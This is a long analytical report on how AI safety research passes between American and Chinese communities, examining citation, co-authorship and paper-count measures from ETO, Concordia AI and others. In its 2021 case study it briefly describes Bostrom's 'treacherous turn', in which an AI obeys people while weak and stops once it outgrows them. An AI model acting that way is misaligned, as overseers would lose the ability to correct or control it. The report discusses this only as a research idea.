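# Measured flows of AI safety research between American and Chinese communities

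## What passes between the two communities and what can be counted

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Researchers in the United States and China read and reuse one another's results in this field while their governments compete over the same technology. A flow is anything that one community produces and the other uses: a citation, a method, a dataset, a model, an idea, or a person who changes jobs. Some flows leave a public record that anyone can count and others leave almost no trace, so estimates of the exchange depend a good deal on which flows they include.

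*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing group that promotes AI safety, found that the most common subject of Chinese papers was alignment. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark the better ones. A second model learns from these judgments to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. RLHF can make a chatbot less likely to help with a crime, but it also makes the chatbot a better product, which complicates any argument about sharing the method.

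### A borrowing from 2021

In June 2021 seven researchers from Peking University published an article in Chinese on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to handle every kind of intelligent task. Two of the seven, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, belonged to a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, and the article came out of a consulting project for the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Its discussion of motives leans on *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, took from Bostrom the "treacherous turn", the point at which an AI that obeyed people while it was weak may stop obeying because it has outgrown them. They also took over Bostrom's four ways of choosing an AI's motives in advance:

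- direct specification, which means writing down rules or goals;
- domesticity, which means giving the system ambitions too modest to be dangerous;
- augmentation, which starts from a system with good motives and makes it more capable;
- indirect normativity, which means specifying a procedure by which the system works out its own standards.

They illustrated the weakness of written goals with an AI that has to keep people smiling and does so by stimulating their facial muscles. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and others, as an example of work already under way abroad. They wrote that China lagged behind the international frontier on AGI safety, and they urged countries to share results.

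This flow is unusually easy to see, but the standard measures still capture it poorly. Liu and colleagues list 23 references, ten of them in English. A citation count gives Bostrom's book the same weight as a survey of meta-learning, although the article cites the book in five places. Bostrom's affiliation was British, so a count of Chinese citations to American work would leave out the article's largest borrowing but include its passing mention of *Concrete Problems*.

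Other similarities between the article and Western work have no citation to explain them. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which examines the views of Huang and two other scientists, compares the article's three sources of risk (models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, uncontrollable consciousness) with an older Western division into assurance, robustness and specification, and says the ideas "rhyme". Liu and colleagues may have absorbed the Western scheme from their reading, or they may have reached something similar on their own, since Huang had been writing about machines that surpass the brain since 2015. The essay also criticizes the article's quality. "Consciousness" means the ability to learn efficiently in one passage and a tendency to escape control in another. The Beijing Academy of AI, the state-backed lab that Huang chairs,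 has not become a major producer of safety research. The citations establish that Liu and colleagues knew Bostrom's book, but only reading the article can settle how well they understood it, and whether anyone acted on it is a separate question.

The article's own influence is just as hard to measure. The journal's website shows 23,817 visits and no citations. Visit counts are crude, and the website may not record citations made elsewhere, but someone who relied on the citation count alone would conclude that the article had no influence.

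### One word for safety and security

Most of the risks in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) are ones that an English-speaking specialist would file under safety, but the journal's English title calls them security risks. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. Concordia AI uses "safety" for concerns about broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and "security" for stopping others from attacking or compromising the systems. The article's English title, abstract and keywords use only "security", so a search for "AI safety" would miss one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of the subject. Searching Chinese databases for *anquan* also brings in work on data protection and network defence.

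The word *anquan* has caused trouble in politics too. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed *anquan* commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says they closely mirror promises that AI developers from around the world made at a summit in Seoul. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw in them a surprising consensus between leading American and Chinese developers on safeguards against catastrophe.

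Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks this reading is mistaken. He points to a standard that China's internet regulator issued a few months later, also in the name of *anquan*. It requires developers to test their models for 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first, using at least 2,000 questions that are refreshed monthly. Ten of the seventeen signatories helped draft it. Colville infers that the companies probably understood the pledge in the same way, with political security first. This evidence is indirect, since a company may test for political content because the law requires it and also test whether its models help with weapons. But it is enough to show that a count of Chinese "safety" commitments or documents is useless until someone has read them and sorted them by subject.

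### Kinds of flow and the traces they leave

Joint papers are the clearest evidence of exchange between the two communities. A joint paper has at least one author at an American institution and at least one at a Chinese institution, whatever the authors' nationalities, and publication databases record those affiliations. This rule is harder to apply to companies that operate in both countries. Concordia AI kept a ByteDance team on its 2024 list of eleven key Chinese groups but left it off the chart of their locations, because the researchers who did the safety work were in the United States. The same list includes Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's lab in China.

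Joint work also appears in documents that such databases may not cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes contributions from Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley. Employees of the Chinese company Ant Group were the main writers of an April 2024 international standard for testing the security of language models. It was one of two standards that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among many others, helped to write or review.

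Citations are far more numerous than joint papers. They also have a direction, so Chinese use of American work can be counted separately from American use of Chinese work. Their weakness, which the 2021 article illustrates, is that readers can't tell from a reference list how much a paper drew on the work it cites.

Borrowed methods are visible in a paper's text when researchers name them. For example, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and a Chinese institute set out in a preprint to improve on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model against a written list of principles. When researchers don't name a source, resemblance is the only evidence of borrowing. Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, describes such a case in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. At an event in Shanghai, a speaker presented a way to confine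 a model's dangerous abilities to particular components, which a developer could then switch off or remove. The idea closely resembled work by the American firm AE Studio and Anthropic. The podcast's producers searched in English and Chinese and found no written version of the talk. Labenz believes the Chinese team arrived at the idea independently, which would mean that it did not pass from one community to the other.

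The use of datasets and models can be traced through code and the experimental sections of papers. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* records that OpenCompass, a testing platform from Shanghai AI Lab, includes outside benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) such as TruthfulQA, which measures how truthful a model's answers are. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, usually also have download counts, but these don't show who downloaded a model or what they did with it.

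The movement of people is harder to track. A researcher's move becomes visible when they publish under a new affiliation, but publication doesn't show what they learned in the old job. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab, worked at IBM in the United States for more than a decade. In October 2026 ByteDance's research unit, Seed, began a worldwide search for ten safety researchers. If they come from American labs and then publish nothing, no database will record the move. Visits leave even less of a record. A Concordia AI delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco that same month, and the public record of the briefing is a news report, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026), with no paper or citation attached. Closed meetings between experts can sometimes be counted. Concordia AI counted eight unofficial or semi-official AI dialogues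 between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024, two of them focused on frontier safety and governance, but what the participants learned from each other was not made public.

People, outlets and organisations also carry ideas between the two communities by translating them. The translations are easy to find, but their influence is harder to trace. A Chinese edition of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book on alignment, came with Huang Tiejun's endorsement in 2021. A reader who picks up an idea there may later cite the English original, the Chinese edition or nothing.

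Some flows are known only because people have talked about them. Managers at a large Chinese technology company told Labenz that they have an AI agent survey American safety debates and write them a daily report. At the launch of a safety hub at Tsinghua University, Labenz saw slides with the logos of METR, Redwood Research and other Western safety organisations, credited as earlier work and inspiration. This is one visitor's account, given on a podcast that Anthropic sponsors, and the people and companies are unnamed. Labenz paid for the trip. Labenz judges that ideas have moved mostly from West to East, but an American travelling in China is much better placed to notice what Chinese researchers have taken up than what went the other way.

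### Who does the research

In the United States, AI safety research happens at company labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, and universities. The non-profits matter more than their size suggests. According to Labenz, the field began in non-profits, as a fringe concern funded by a few wealthy donors.

China has few organisations of that type. Concordia AI's July 2026 report identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored roughly one paper in ten, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). These totals depend on how a key group is defined. In 2024 Concordia AI counted a group if one of its researchers had been among the last two or three authors, where supervisors are usually listed, on at least three papers about frontier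 safety. Under that stricter rule, its list shrank from thirteen groups to eleven while output was rising.

Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of AI are both government-backed. A national network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has existed since February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to the safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Companies began organised safety work later. When ByteDance's Seed announced its alignment department in October 2026, Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) relayed a report that no other frontier lab in China had one.

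Law and funding help explain why the non-profits are missing. A foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project must go through the partner's bank account. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers have "basically no money", though EconoTimes notes that the available donation figures do not separate out AI safety.

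The difference in make-up affects the measurements. Professors need publications, while American non-profits and company labs release much of their work as web posts and technical reports, so a count of papers probably captures more of the Chinese community's work than of the American community's. The difference also affects conversation. Labenz asked a Chinese professor with many safety papers whether colleagues compared "p(doom)" (their personal estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe) over lunch. They did not, and the professor was surprised to hear that Americans do.

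### Who wants the measurements

Some people want to know whether safety knowledge reaches every developer able to build a dangerous system, because an accident or misuse can cause harm outside the country where the model was built. Labenz notes that Chinese authorities might manage to remove a harmful open-weight model from services inside China, but could not recall copies abroad. Labenz also found the safeguards on Chinese models weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, though much less clearly weaker than those of other American companies. People with this concern would not count a safety method as having reached Chinese developers if Chinese researchers cite it but Chinese companies never use it.

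Others ask whether the exchange helps a rival. Safety techniques and commercially useful ones overlap, as RLHF shows, and a researcher who moves abroad takes general skills along with any knowledge of safety. If leadership in AI brings economic and military power, a country that shares freely may be giving some of that power away. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that President Trump still intended to outpace China after meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, even though the two governments had just agreed to hold talks on AI. Someone told Labenz that some people in China are also suspicious and regard AI safety as a Western operation to slow the country down, but Labenz met nobody who held that view.

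A rise in joint papers can please those who favour exchange, because it means that knowledge is spreading, and alarm those who fear it, because a competitor is gaining access to that knowledge. Those who favour exchange still need evidence that it changes how developers train and test their models. Those who fear it need evidence that contact gives a rival lab something it could not have got from the published papers.

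## Counting safety papers on each side

Any measure of exchange between the two communities needs a count of the safety papers each one produces. Fifty joint papers would be a large share of the output of a field that publishes two hundred papers a year, but a tiny share if the field publishes ten thousand. Making the count requires deciding which papers are about safety and which country each paper belongs to.

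The choice of what counts as a safety paper can change the total more than tenfold. In early 2024, Concordia AI was finding nearly 15 Chinese safety papers a month. Figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), imply about 175 a month for that year. ETO counts almost any work on making AI systems reliable or fair, while Concordia AI counts only work on the most advanced models.

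### Which papers are about safety

ETO's deliberately broad definition covers research that helps AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. It includes work on alignment, monitoring and controlling AI systems, explainability (showing why a model gave a particular output), robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, and removing unwanted bias. For example, a method that stops a credit-scoring program from discriminating by race qualifies. The definition excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, as well as research agendas, opinion polls of researchers and studies that measure safety research. Papers that mainly define questions for others to answer are also less likely to qualify, which could exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the best-known papers in the field.

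ETO could not read every AI paper, so it trained a model to imitate its staff's judgments. The staff read 2,806 titles and abstracts and marked each paper as safety research or not. ETO then wrote 83 simple rules, most of them keyword searches, used them to guess the labels of these papers and 15,000 others, and trained the model on the guesses. ETO's *Documentation* for the Merged Academic Corpus, its database of more than 280 million scholarly works, reports a precision of 73.1%, meaning that about 27 of every 100 papers the model labels as safety research are not, and a recall of 79.8%, meaning that the model misses about 20 of every 100 real safety papers. These errors largely cancel in the total, so 100 papers in the count correspond to about 92 real ones. People also disagree about which papers are safety research. When other researchers at CSET independently marked 256 of the same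 papers, their answers matched in 75% of cases.

Some of the rules took publication year into account. A model trained on the labels they produced may therefore classify more papers from later years as safety research partly because of their date, which would exaggerate growth. ETO doesn't say how large this effect is. It should affect American and Chinese papers alike, so it is a bigger problem for claims about the field's growth rate than for comparisons between the two countries.

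Concordia AI used much narrower criteria. For *The State of AI Safety in China*, it collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 and kept only those about large general-purpose models or models for scientific research. It left out safety papers on smaller models so that it could be confident about everything in the dataset. It sorted the papers it kept into alignment, robustness, monitoring and "systemic safety", which includes work on cyberattacks and the misuse of AI in science.

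One of the report's main findings was that there is little Chinese work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. But Concordia AI noted that much of this work uses models too small for its dataset, so the narrow selection rule explains some of the apparent gap.

A third count shows how the boundary of safety research affects the trend. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, to read each title and abstract. It categorized truthfulness, explainability and fairness separately, leaving 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. ETO, which defines safety broadly, put it at about 2% of all AI research in two analyses a year apart. The two sources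 cover different publications and partly different years, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, it makes sense that the narrowly defined field grew faster, because fairness and robustness were already active subjects in 2019, while research on deceptive or dangerous models hardly existed.

The conference count has no breakdown by country, but it supports the suspicion that counting papers understates American work. It includes only nine papers on control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its developers. Redwood Research, an American non-profit, specialises in control, and much of this work comes out as preprints, reports and blog posts.

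### Which country a paper belongs to

Both organisations assign papers to countries mainly by affiliation, the institution an author lists on the paper. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the website where it publishes the counts, gives the example of a professor born and raised in Chicago who moves to the University of Tokyo, and whose papers count for Japan from then on. By the same rule, every paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. Finding out where Chinese-born researchers work requires biographical data, which ETO's database doesn't contain.

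ETO classifies authors by the country of their employer, but its wording sometimes suggests nationality. In the notes on its country table, ETO warns that some papers lack information about "author nationality". Its first analysis also used the terms "American authors" and "Chinese authors", so someone quoting it could easily conclude that ETO had counted people by citizenship. ETO changed the terms to "American-affiliated" and "Chinese-affiliated" in its second analysis.

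Papers with authors in both countries can be counted in different ways. Suppose a paper has three authors at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one at Stanford. Under whole counting, China and the United States each get one paper. Under fractional counting, they share a single credit, split either equally or by number of authors (0.75 for China and 0.25 for the United States). ETO uses whole counting. Concordia AI counts a paper in full if Chinese authors made a "substantial contribution" and otherwise excludes it, so someone has to judge whether this paper qualifies.

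Whole counting measures how many papers a country's institutions contributed to, while fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much of the work they did. Whole counting also favors the country with fewer papers, because joint papers make up a larger share of its total. ETO credits the United States with 11,829 papers for 2019–2024 and China with 6,772, a ratio of 1.75 to 1. If 1,000 of these were joint US–Chinese papers with no third country involved, splitting the credit equally would subtract 500 from each total and raise the ratio to 1.81.

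Companies with laboratories abroad are harder to assign to a country. When an organisation has an entry in ROR, a public registry of research institutions, ETO uses the country listed there and ignores where the author works. A ByteDance researcher in California who signs as "ByteDance" will therefore probably count as Chinese. A researcher at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing could count for either country, depending on whether ETO's software matches the name to a separate entry for the lab or to Microsoft as a whole. Concordia AI's 2024 list includes both teams, although Microsoft Research Asia qualifies only by location and ByteDance's team only by ownership.

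These cases also affect the count of joint papers. If Microsoft Research Asia counts as American, a paper it writes with a Beijing university counts as a US-China collaboration. A paper by ByteDance staff in California and colleagues in Shanghai may be counted as purely Chinese. An author can also list two employers, one in each country, and under ETO's rule a paper by that author alone counts for both countries.

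ETO's total for China may also leave out Hong Kong's universities. ETO treats any place with its own code in the international standard for country names as a country, and Hong Kong has one, but according to ETO's documentation, special administrative regions "may or may not appear" separately. If ETO counts Hong Kong separately, adding it to China would raise the Chinese total by less than 14%, because Hong Kong is not among ETO's ten leading countries and Japan, in tenth place, has 931 papers. Concordia AI's 2024 report covers Hong Kong, including work led by Ma Yi at the University of Hong Kong.

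Nobody can put a similar limit on the number of missing Chinese-language papers. The Research Almanac includes only papers with an English title or abstract. Even some of those may be missing, because ETO and many other organisations outside China have lost access to databases of Chinese journals. The 2021 article by Liu and colleagues has an English title and abstract, but ETO can count it only if one of its remaining sources covers the journal. These omissions lower the Chinese figures and probably affect writing on policy and engineering practice more than research on frontier models, which Chinese groups often post in English.

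### ETO's figures for 2019–2024

ETO's current tables give the following figures.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Share of world total | 21% | 12% |
| Growth, 2019 to 2024 | 66% | 365% |
| Citations per paper | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Papers among the most cited | 1,643 | 916 |
| Share of the most cited | 30% | 16% |
| Citations per paper, most cited only | 235.3 | 171.8 |

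The last three rows come from a table that is easy to mistake for the full one because both have the same column notes. Its numbers fit the Research Almanac's "top-cited" setting, which shows only the 10% of papers with the most citations in each year. If 1,643 papers are 30% of the total and 916 are 16%, the total is about 5,600. The same calculation on the full table gives about 56,000, ten times as many.

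The gap between the two countries narrowed quickly from 2019 to 2024, which the six-year totals don't show. If output grew at a steady rate in each country, the United States went from about 1,500 papers in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, and China from about 460 to 2,100. The American lead would then have shrunk from more than three to one to about 1.2 to one. These yearly figures are estimates, but even without assuming steady growth, ETO's growth rates imply that the ratio of American to Chinese papers fell by a factor of 2.8. The main doubt is about 2024, because ETO warns that its data for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. Papers from one country may also reach ETO's sources sooner than papers from the other.

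The citation averages make Chinese papers look weaker than they probably are. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and most Chinese papers are new because the country's output has more than quadrupled. Similarly, India's output grew by 1,481%, and its papers average 13 citations. The top-cited table avoids this problem by comparing papers only with others from the same year. In that table, 13.9% of American papers and 13.5% of Chinese papers reach the top tenth, compared with 10.2% for Germany and 19.4% for Australia. The United States does have more papers with extremely high citation counts, as the averages in the last row of the table suggest.

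The same pattern appears among universities. Carnegie Mellon University has the most papers, 646, followed by Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Tsinghua has more of the most cited papers, 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, but Carnegie Mellon's average 366 citations each and Tsinghua's average 163. Among Chinese companies, Tencent has 162 papers, Alibaba 125 and Baidu 76. These counts include work on fairness, explainability and ordinary robustness, so they don't show how much Tencent studies the risk of losing control of AI.

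ETO's classifier may also be more accurate for one country than for the other. ETO publishes error rates for its test papers as a whole, not by country. If 80% of the American papers in the count really were about safety but only 65% of the Chinese ones were, the true ratio would be about 2.1 to one instead of 1.75. If those percentages were swapped, it would be about 1.4. Anyone who needs a precise ratio would have to read a sample of papers from each country.

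### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

ETO has published this count three times, and comparing the results gives the impression that American safety research has collapsed. *The state of global AI safety research* covered 2017–2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* updated it a year later with data for 2018–2023.

| Years covered | All papers | US share | China share | US share of most cited | China share of most cited |
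|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Papers with no recorded country explain part of the fall. ETO includes them in the world total but can't credit them to any country, so they lower every country's share. There seem to be a great many of them, since the ten leading countries together have fewer than 32,000 of the 56,000 papers in the current table, and accounting for the rest would take another 26 countries as productive as Japan.

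These papers probably caused more than half of the drop from 40% to 30%. The world total rose by about 15,000 between the two posts. The percentages imply that the United States gained about 1,500 papers, China 1,800 and Europe 2,400, which leaves more than 9,000. Researchers in other countries are unlikely to have written most of those, since India, Canada, Australia and Japan together have fewer than 6,000 papers in the entire current table. Counting only the papers credited to the United States, China and Europe removes the effect. The American share of that sum fell from 56% to 50%, a drop of about a tenth, whereas the American share of the world total fell by a quarter.

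Another cause of the drop from 30% to 21% must be that ETO removed papers from the American total. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is 13,500 American papers, but the current table has only 11,829. The number should have gone up, because the period had moved forward by a year, replacing 2018 with 2024, when American output was higher.

ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes two changes that would change country counts. ETO dropped Web of Science, a commercial index, and lost about 7% of its publications. It also began to identify affiliations with its own software, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations across the database but lowered some countries' counts by correcting errors. ETO's log dates the update to October 2025.

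A rough calculation separates the effect of losing Web of Science from that of the corrected affiliations. When output grows steadily, moving a six-year period forward by one year raises the total by one year's growth. At ETO's growth rates, the American count should have risen from 13,500 to about 14,900 and the Chinese count from 5,400 to about 7,300. The current figures are 21% and 8% below that. ETO found that the loss of Web of Science affected regions and fields fairly evenly. A loss of about 7% on each side would account for nearly all of the Chinese shortfall but leave a gap of about 2,000 American papers, most likely due to the corrected affiliations. Without the two changes, the American share would have been about 25%.

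Together, missing affiliations and changes to the dataset account for roughly half of the fall from 40% to 21%. That share could be higher, because the calculation for the second drop doesn't account for a further rise in papers without a country. The rest of the fall is real and reflects faster growth in China and elsewhere. If ETO's corrections were right, the earlier American figures were too high.

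The ratio of American to Chinese papers is safer to quote than either country's share, because papers without a country don't affect it unless they come disproportionately from one side. The ratio should still come from a single release, since it fell from 3.3 to 2.5 to 1.75 across the three releases, and some of that change is due to corrected affiliations. ETO's commentary doesn't always match its numbers. Its second post says that among the most cited papers American authors had slipped "a couple percentage points" relative to Europeans, but the American share had fallen from 58% to 44% and the European share had risen from 15% to 17%.

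### Concordia AI's monthly counts

Concordia AI is part of the community it measures. Besides research, it does consulting, organises meetings, advises on policy and tests AI models. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but DeepSeek could not change the findings and the fee didn't depend on them. Concordia AI also worked with Shanghai AI Lab, one of the most productive groups in its dataset, on a framework for managing frontier risks, as AI Frontiers describes. It therefore has some interest in showing that Chinese safety research is growing. But it published the list of papers behind its 2024 report, so sceptics can check each entry, whereas ETO's licences prevent it from releasing its full database.

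The 2026 edition of the report covers July 2025 to June 2026. It came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive website, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The figures below for 2025 and 2026 are from EconoTimes's account of that edition, and the earlier ones are from the 2024 edition.

| Period | Chinese frontier safety papers per month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | seven-month average |
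| November 2023 to spring 2024 | nearly 15 | six-month average |
| June 2025 | about 36 | single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | single month |

A trend line through these four numbers would be misleading, because chance affects a single month's count more than a six-month average. If papers appear at random around a true average of 36 a month, a single month can easily bring anything from 24 to 48. On the same assumption, the rise from 36 to 57 is compatible with real growth of about 4% to 140%. Counts also vary systematically from month to month because researchers hurry to finish papers before conference deadlines, and June and April fall at different points in that calendar.

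Other evidence suggests that April 2026 was not unusual. Nathan Labenz, who looked at the companion website for Cognitive Revolution, puts output at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026 and calls this a more than tenfold rise from "a couple" a month in 2023. Concordia AI's average for most of 2023 was 6 a month, and a rise from 6 to 57 is slightly less than tenfold. The growth is large on either account, but the starting figure is so small that the multiple depends heavily on which months of 2023 are counted.

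Some of the growth may come from researchers who kept the same topic but switched to testing large models as these became easier to obtain. Concordia AI's 2024 rule excluded papers on fooling small image classifiers but included papers on fooling large language models, so a robustness specialist could enter the dataset just by making that switch. ETO would have counted that person's papers all along, which may be one reason its Chinese growth rate, 365% over five years, is so much lower.

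### Identifying research groups

Concordia AI also used its list of papers to find the most important Chinese groups. To qualify in 2024, a group needed one researcher who had been an "anchor" author, meaning one of the last two or three names listed, on at least three papers.

The rule depends more on individual researchers than on institutions. Concordia AI merged two centres at Tsinghua into one group because the same professor, Huang Minlie, led the relevant work at both. It also removed five other groups from its 2023 list for lack of recent papers and added four. These changes reduced the total from thirteen to eleven. A group with six safety papers would have failed if three professors had each supervised two, while a group with three papers passed if one professor had supervised them all. The rule also works badly for papers that list their authors alphabetically and for company reports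 with dozens of names.

The number of key groups rose from eleven to 28 by July 2026, but if Concordia AI still requires three papers, the threshold has become much easier to meet because China now produces far more papers in a year. A group that kept a constant share of Chinese output could have missed the threshold in 2024 and met it in 2026. Still, the 28 groups show that the work has spread well beyond a few laboratories. Shanghai AI Lab contributed to only about one paper in ten, which also suggests that the work is widely spread. That figure uses whole counting, so the lab gets full credit even for papers on which it was a minor partner.

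Concordia AI also tried to judge the quality of the groups. Eight of the eleven groups in 2024 had an anchor author with a best-paper award or nomination from a major conference, or a place on a Stanford list of the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. These honours reward a whole career, and most are probably for work unrelated to safety.

### Making the two sides comparable

Concordia AI doesn't count American papers, so its figures can't show who is ahead in frontier safety research or by how much. Labenz asked AI chatbots for a comparable number and got estimates from 50 to a few hundred papers a month for the United States or the English-speaking world. That range, compared with 57 Chinese papers, allows anything from rough equality to an American lead of five to one or more. The chatbots provided no list of papers, so nobody can check their estimates.

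A researcher could build a proper comparison from public data. CSET has released the labels that its AI safety classifier gives to English-language papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. ETO's *Documentation* for this dataset confirms that ETO uses the same classifier for its own counts. The labels would supply a first broad list, and OpenAlex records the authors' affiliations. A language model could then narrow the list to frontier safety, using the same written definition for both countries. The conference study's instructions and code are public and would be a reasonable starting point.

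The researcher would have to decide how to treat Hong Kong, Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance before seeing any results, and publish both whole and fractional counts. Reading a hundred or so papers from each country would show whether the classifier makes more mistakes on one country's papers. The list would still lack Chinese papers without an English title or abstract, and most of what American non-profits publish only on their websites.

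## Measuring joint authorship

An analyst chooses a set of papers, such as everything accepted at one conference, and extracts the authors' affiliations. The analyst then counts the joint papers and picks a number to divide by. Two analysts who agree on the count can still disagree about whether the countries are working together more or less if they divide by different numbers.

### The formulas

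Let N be the number of papers with known affiliations, A the number with an American institution, C the number with a Chinese one, and J the number with both.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share | J / N | Joint papers as a share of all papers |
| Share of American papers | J / A | How often American papers have a Chinese co-author |
| Share of Chinese papers | J / C | How often Chinese papers have an American co-author |
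| Observed-to-expected ratio | J / (A × C / N) | Joint papers relative to the number expected if affiliations combined at random |

These measures can move in opposite directions. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers 496,577 papers from AI conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021. American papers have become more likely to have a Chinese co-author, while Chinese papers have become slightly less likely to have an American one since 2017. The joint papers are the same in both cases, but their number grew faster than the number of American papers and more slowly than the number of Chinese papers.

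The share of papers with foreign co-authors can also fall while their number rises. According to Scientific American, 26.6% of China's papers in all sciences had foreign co-authors in 2018, about 110,000 papers. By 2023 the share had dropped by 7.2%, which probably means percentage points, but China's output had nearly doubled to 759,000 papers. That gives about 147,000 papers with foreign co-authors, a third more than in 2018, yet the article refers to a "drop in internationally co-authored papers".

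Sometimes the denominator is unclear. The headline of Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) puts collaboration between institutions at 60% of AI papers and international collaboration at 29.9%. The second figure could be a share of all AI papers or only of the collaborative ones, and in the latter case about 18% of AI papers would be international.

### Joint papers at NeurIPS

A WIRED analysis published in January 2026 found 141 joint papers among 5,290 at NeurIPS in 2025, compared with 134 among 4,497 in 2024. The number rose by 5%, but the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7% because the conference grew by 18%. At the 2024 rate there would have been about 158 joint papers in 2025, 17 more than WIRED found. This gap is too small to show a decline, because chance would produce a difference this large about one time in three if the true rate had been the same in both years.

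WIRED extracted the data with a coding model, an AI system that writes and runs programs. Such a model can read each paper's first page itself or write a program that searches for institution names. A search program can miss an affiliation that was scrambled when the PDF was converted to plain text, or count a university that appears only in the acknowledgements. It can also confuse American and Chinese institutions that share a name, such as the Northeastern Universities in Boston and Shenyang.

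False matches distort the count more than usual because joint papers are so rare. If the model wrongly marked 0.3% of the other 5,149 papers as joint, it would add 15 papers, almost as many as the gap between the two years. Missed affiliations also have a larger effect, because the program must find one from each country to identify a joint paper. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which searched the text of papers for safety organisations, estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations. A program with that error rate would miss 19% of the joint papers that have only one author on each side.

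Checking the 141 positive results by hand is easy, but it doesn't show how many joint papers the model missed. Someone who read 300 of the remaining papers and found no joint ones could still not rule out that 1% of the remaining papers, or about 50, are joint. The two totals must also cover the same parts of the conference. NeurIPS has a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, and including it in only one year would change the denominator by hundreds of papers.

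Even if a program extracts every affiliation correctly, someone still has to decide which country a company's overseas lab belongs to, and that choice can affect many papers. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also took affiliations from conference PDFs, lists 612 papers for Microsoft Research Asia and 407 for the rest of Microsoft.

### What chance would predict

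The observed-to-expected ratio accounts for how much each country publishes. If American institutions appear on a quarter of all papers, under random mixing they would also appear on a quarter of Chinese papers, and the ratio would be 1. If they appear on only 5% of Chinese papers, the ratio is 0.2.

Published figures give a rough ratio of observed to expected joint papers for AI as a whole. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), counted 5,399,828 AI papers from 2000 to 2021, of which 1,365,452 were American and 957,840 Chinese. Random mixing would produce about 242,000 joint papers. Stanford HAI, which publishes the yearly AI Index, reported 9,660 joint papers in 2021, five times as many as in 2010. Growth at a steady rate between those years would give about 59,000 papers, and AlShebli and colleagues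 found fewer than 1,000 a year before 2010. The total is therefore at most about 69,000, which makes the ratio a little under 0.3. The two sources define AI differently, so only the rough size of this ratio is reliable.

The same calculation for NeurIPS requires the number of American and Chinese papers. If each country had authors on 40% of the 2025 papers, random mixing would produce about 850 joint papers. WIRED counted 141, which would give a ratio of 0.17. The ratio would reach 1 only if each country had authors on about 16% of the papers, which is implausibly low for the two largest producers of AI research.

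Any two large countries would probably have a ratio well below 1, so a low ratio doesn't mean that Americans and Chinese avoid each other. The baseline is random mixing, but most researchers write with nearby colleagues, students they supervise or people who speak their language. By Caixin's figure, some 40% of AI papers come from a single institution, so hardly any of these could be joint.

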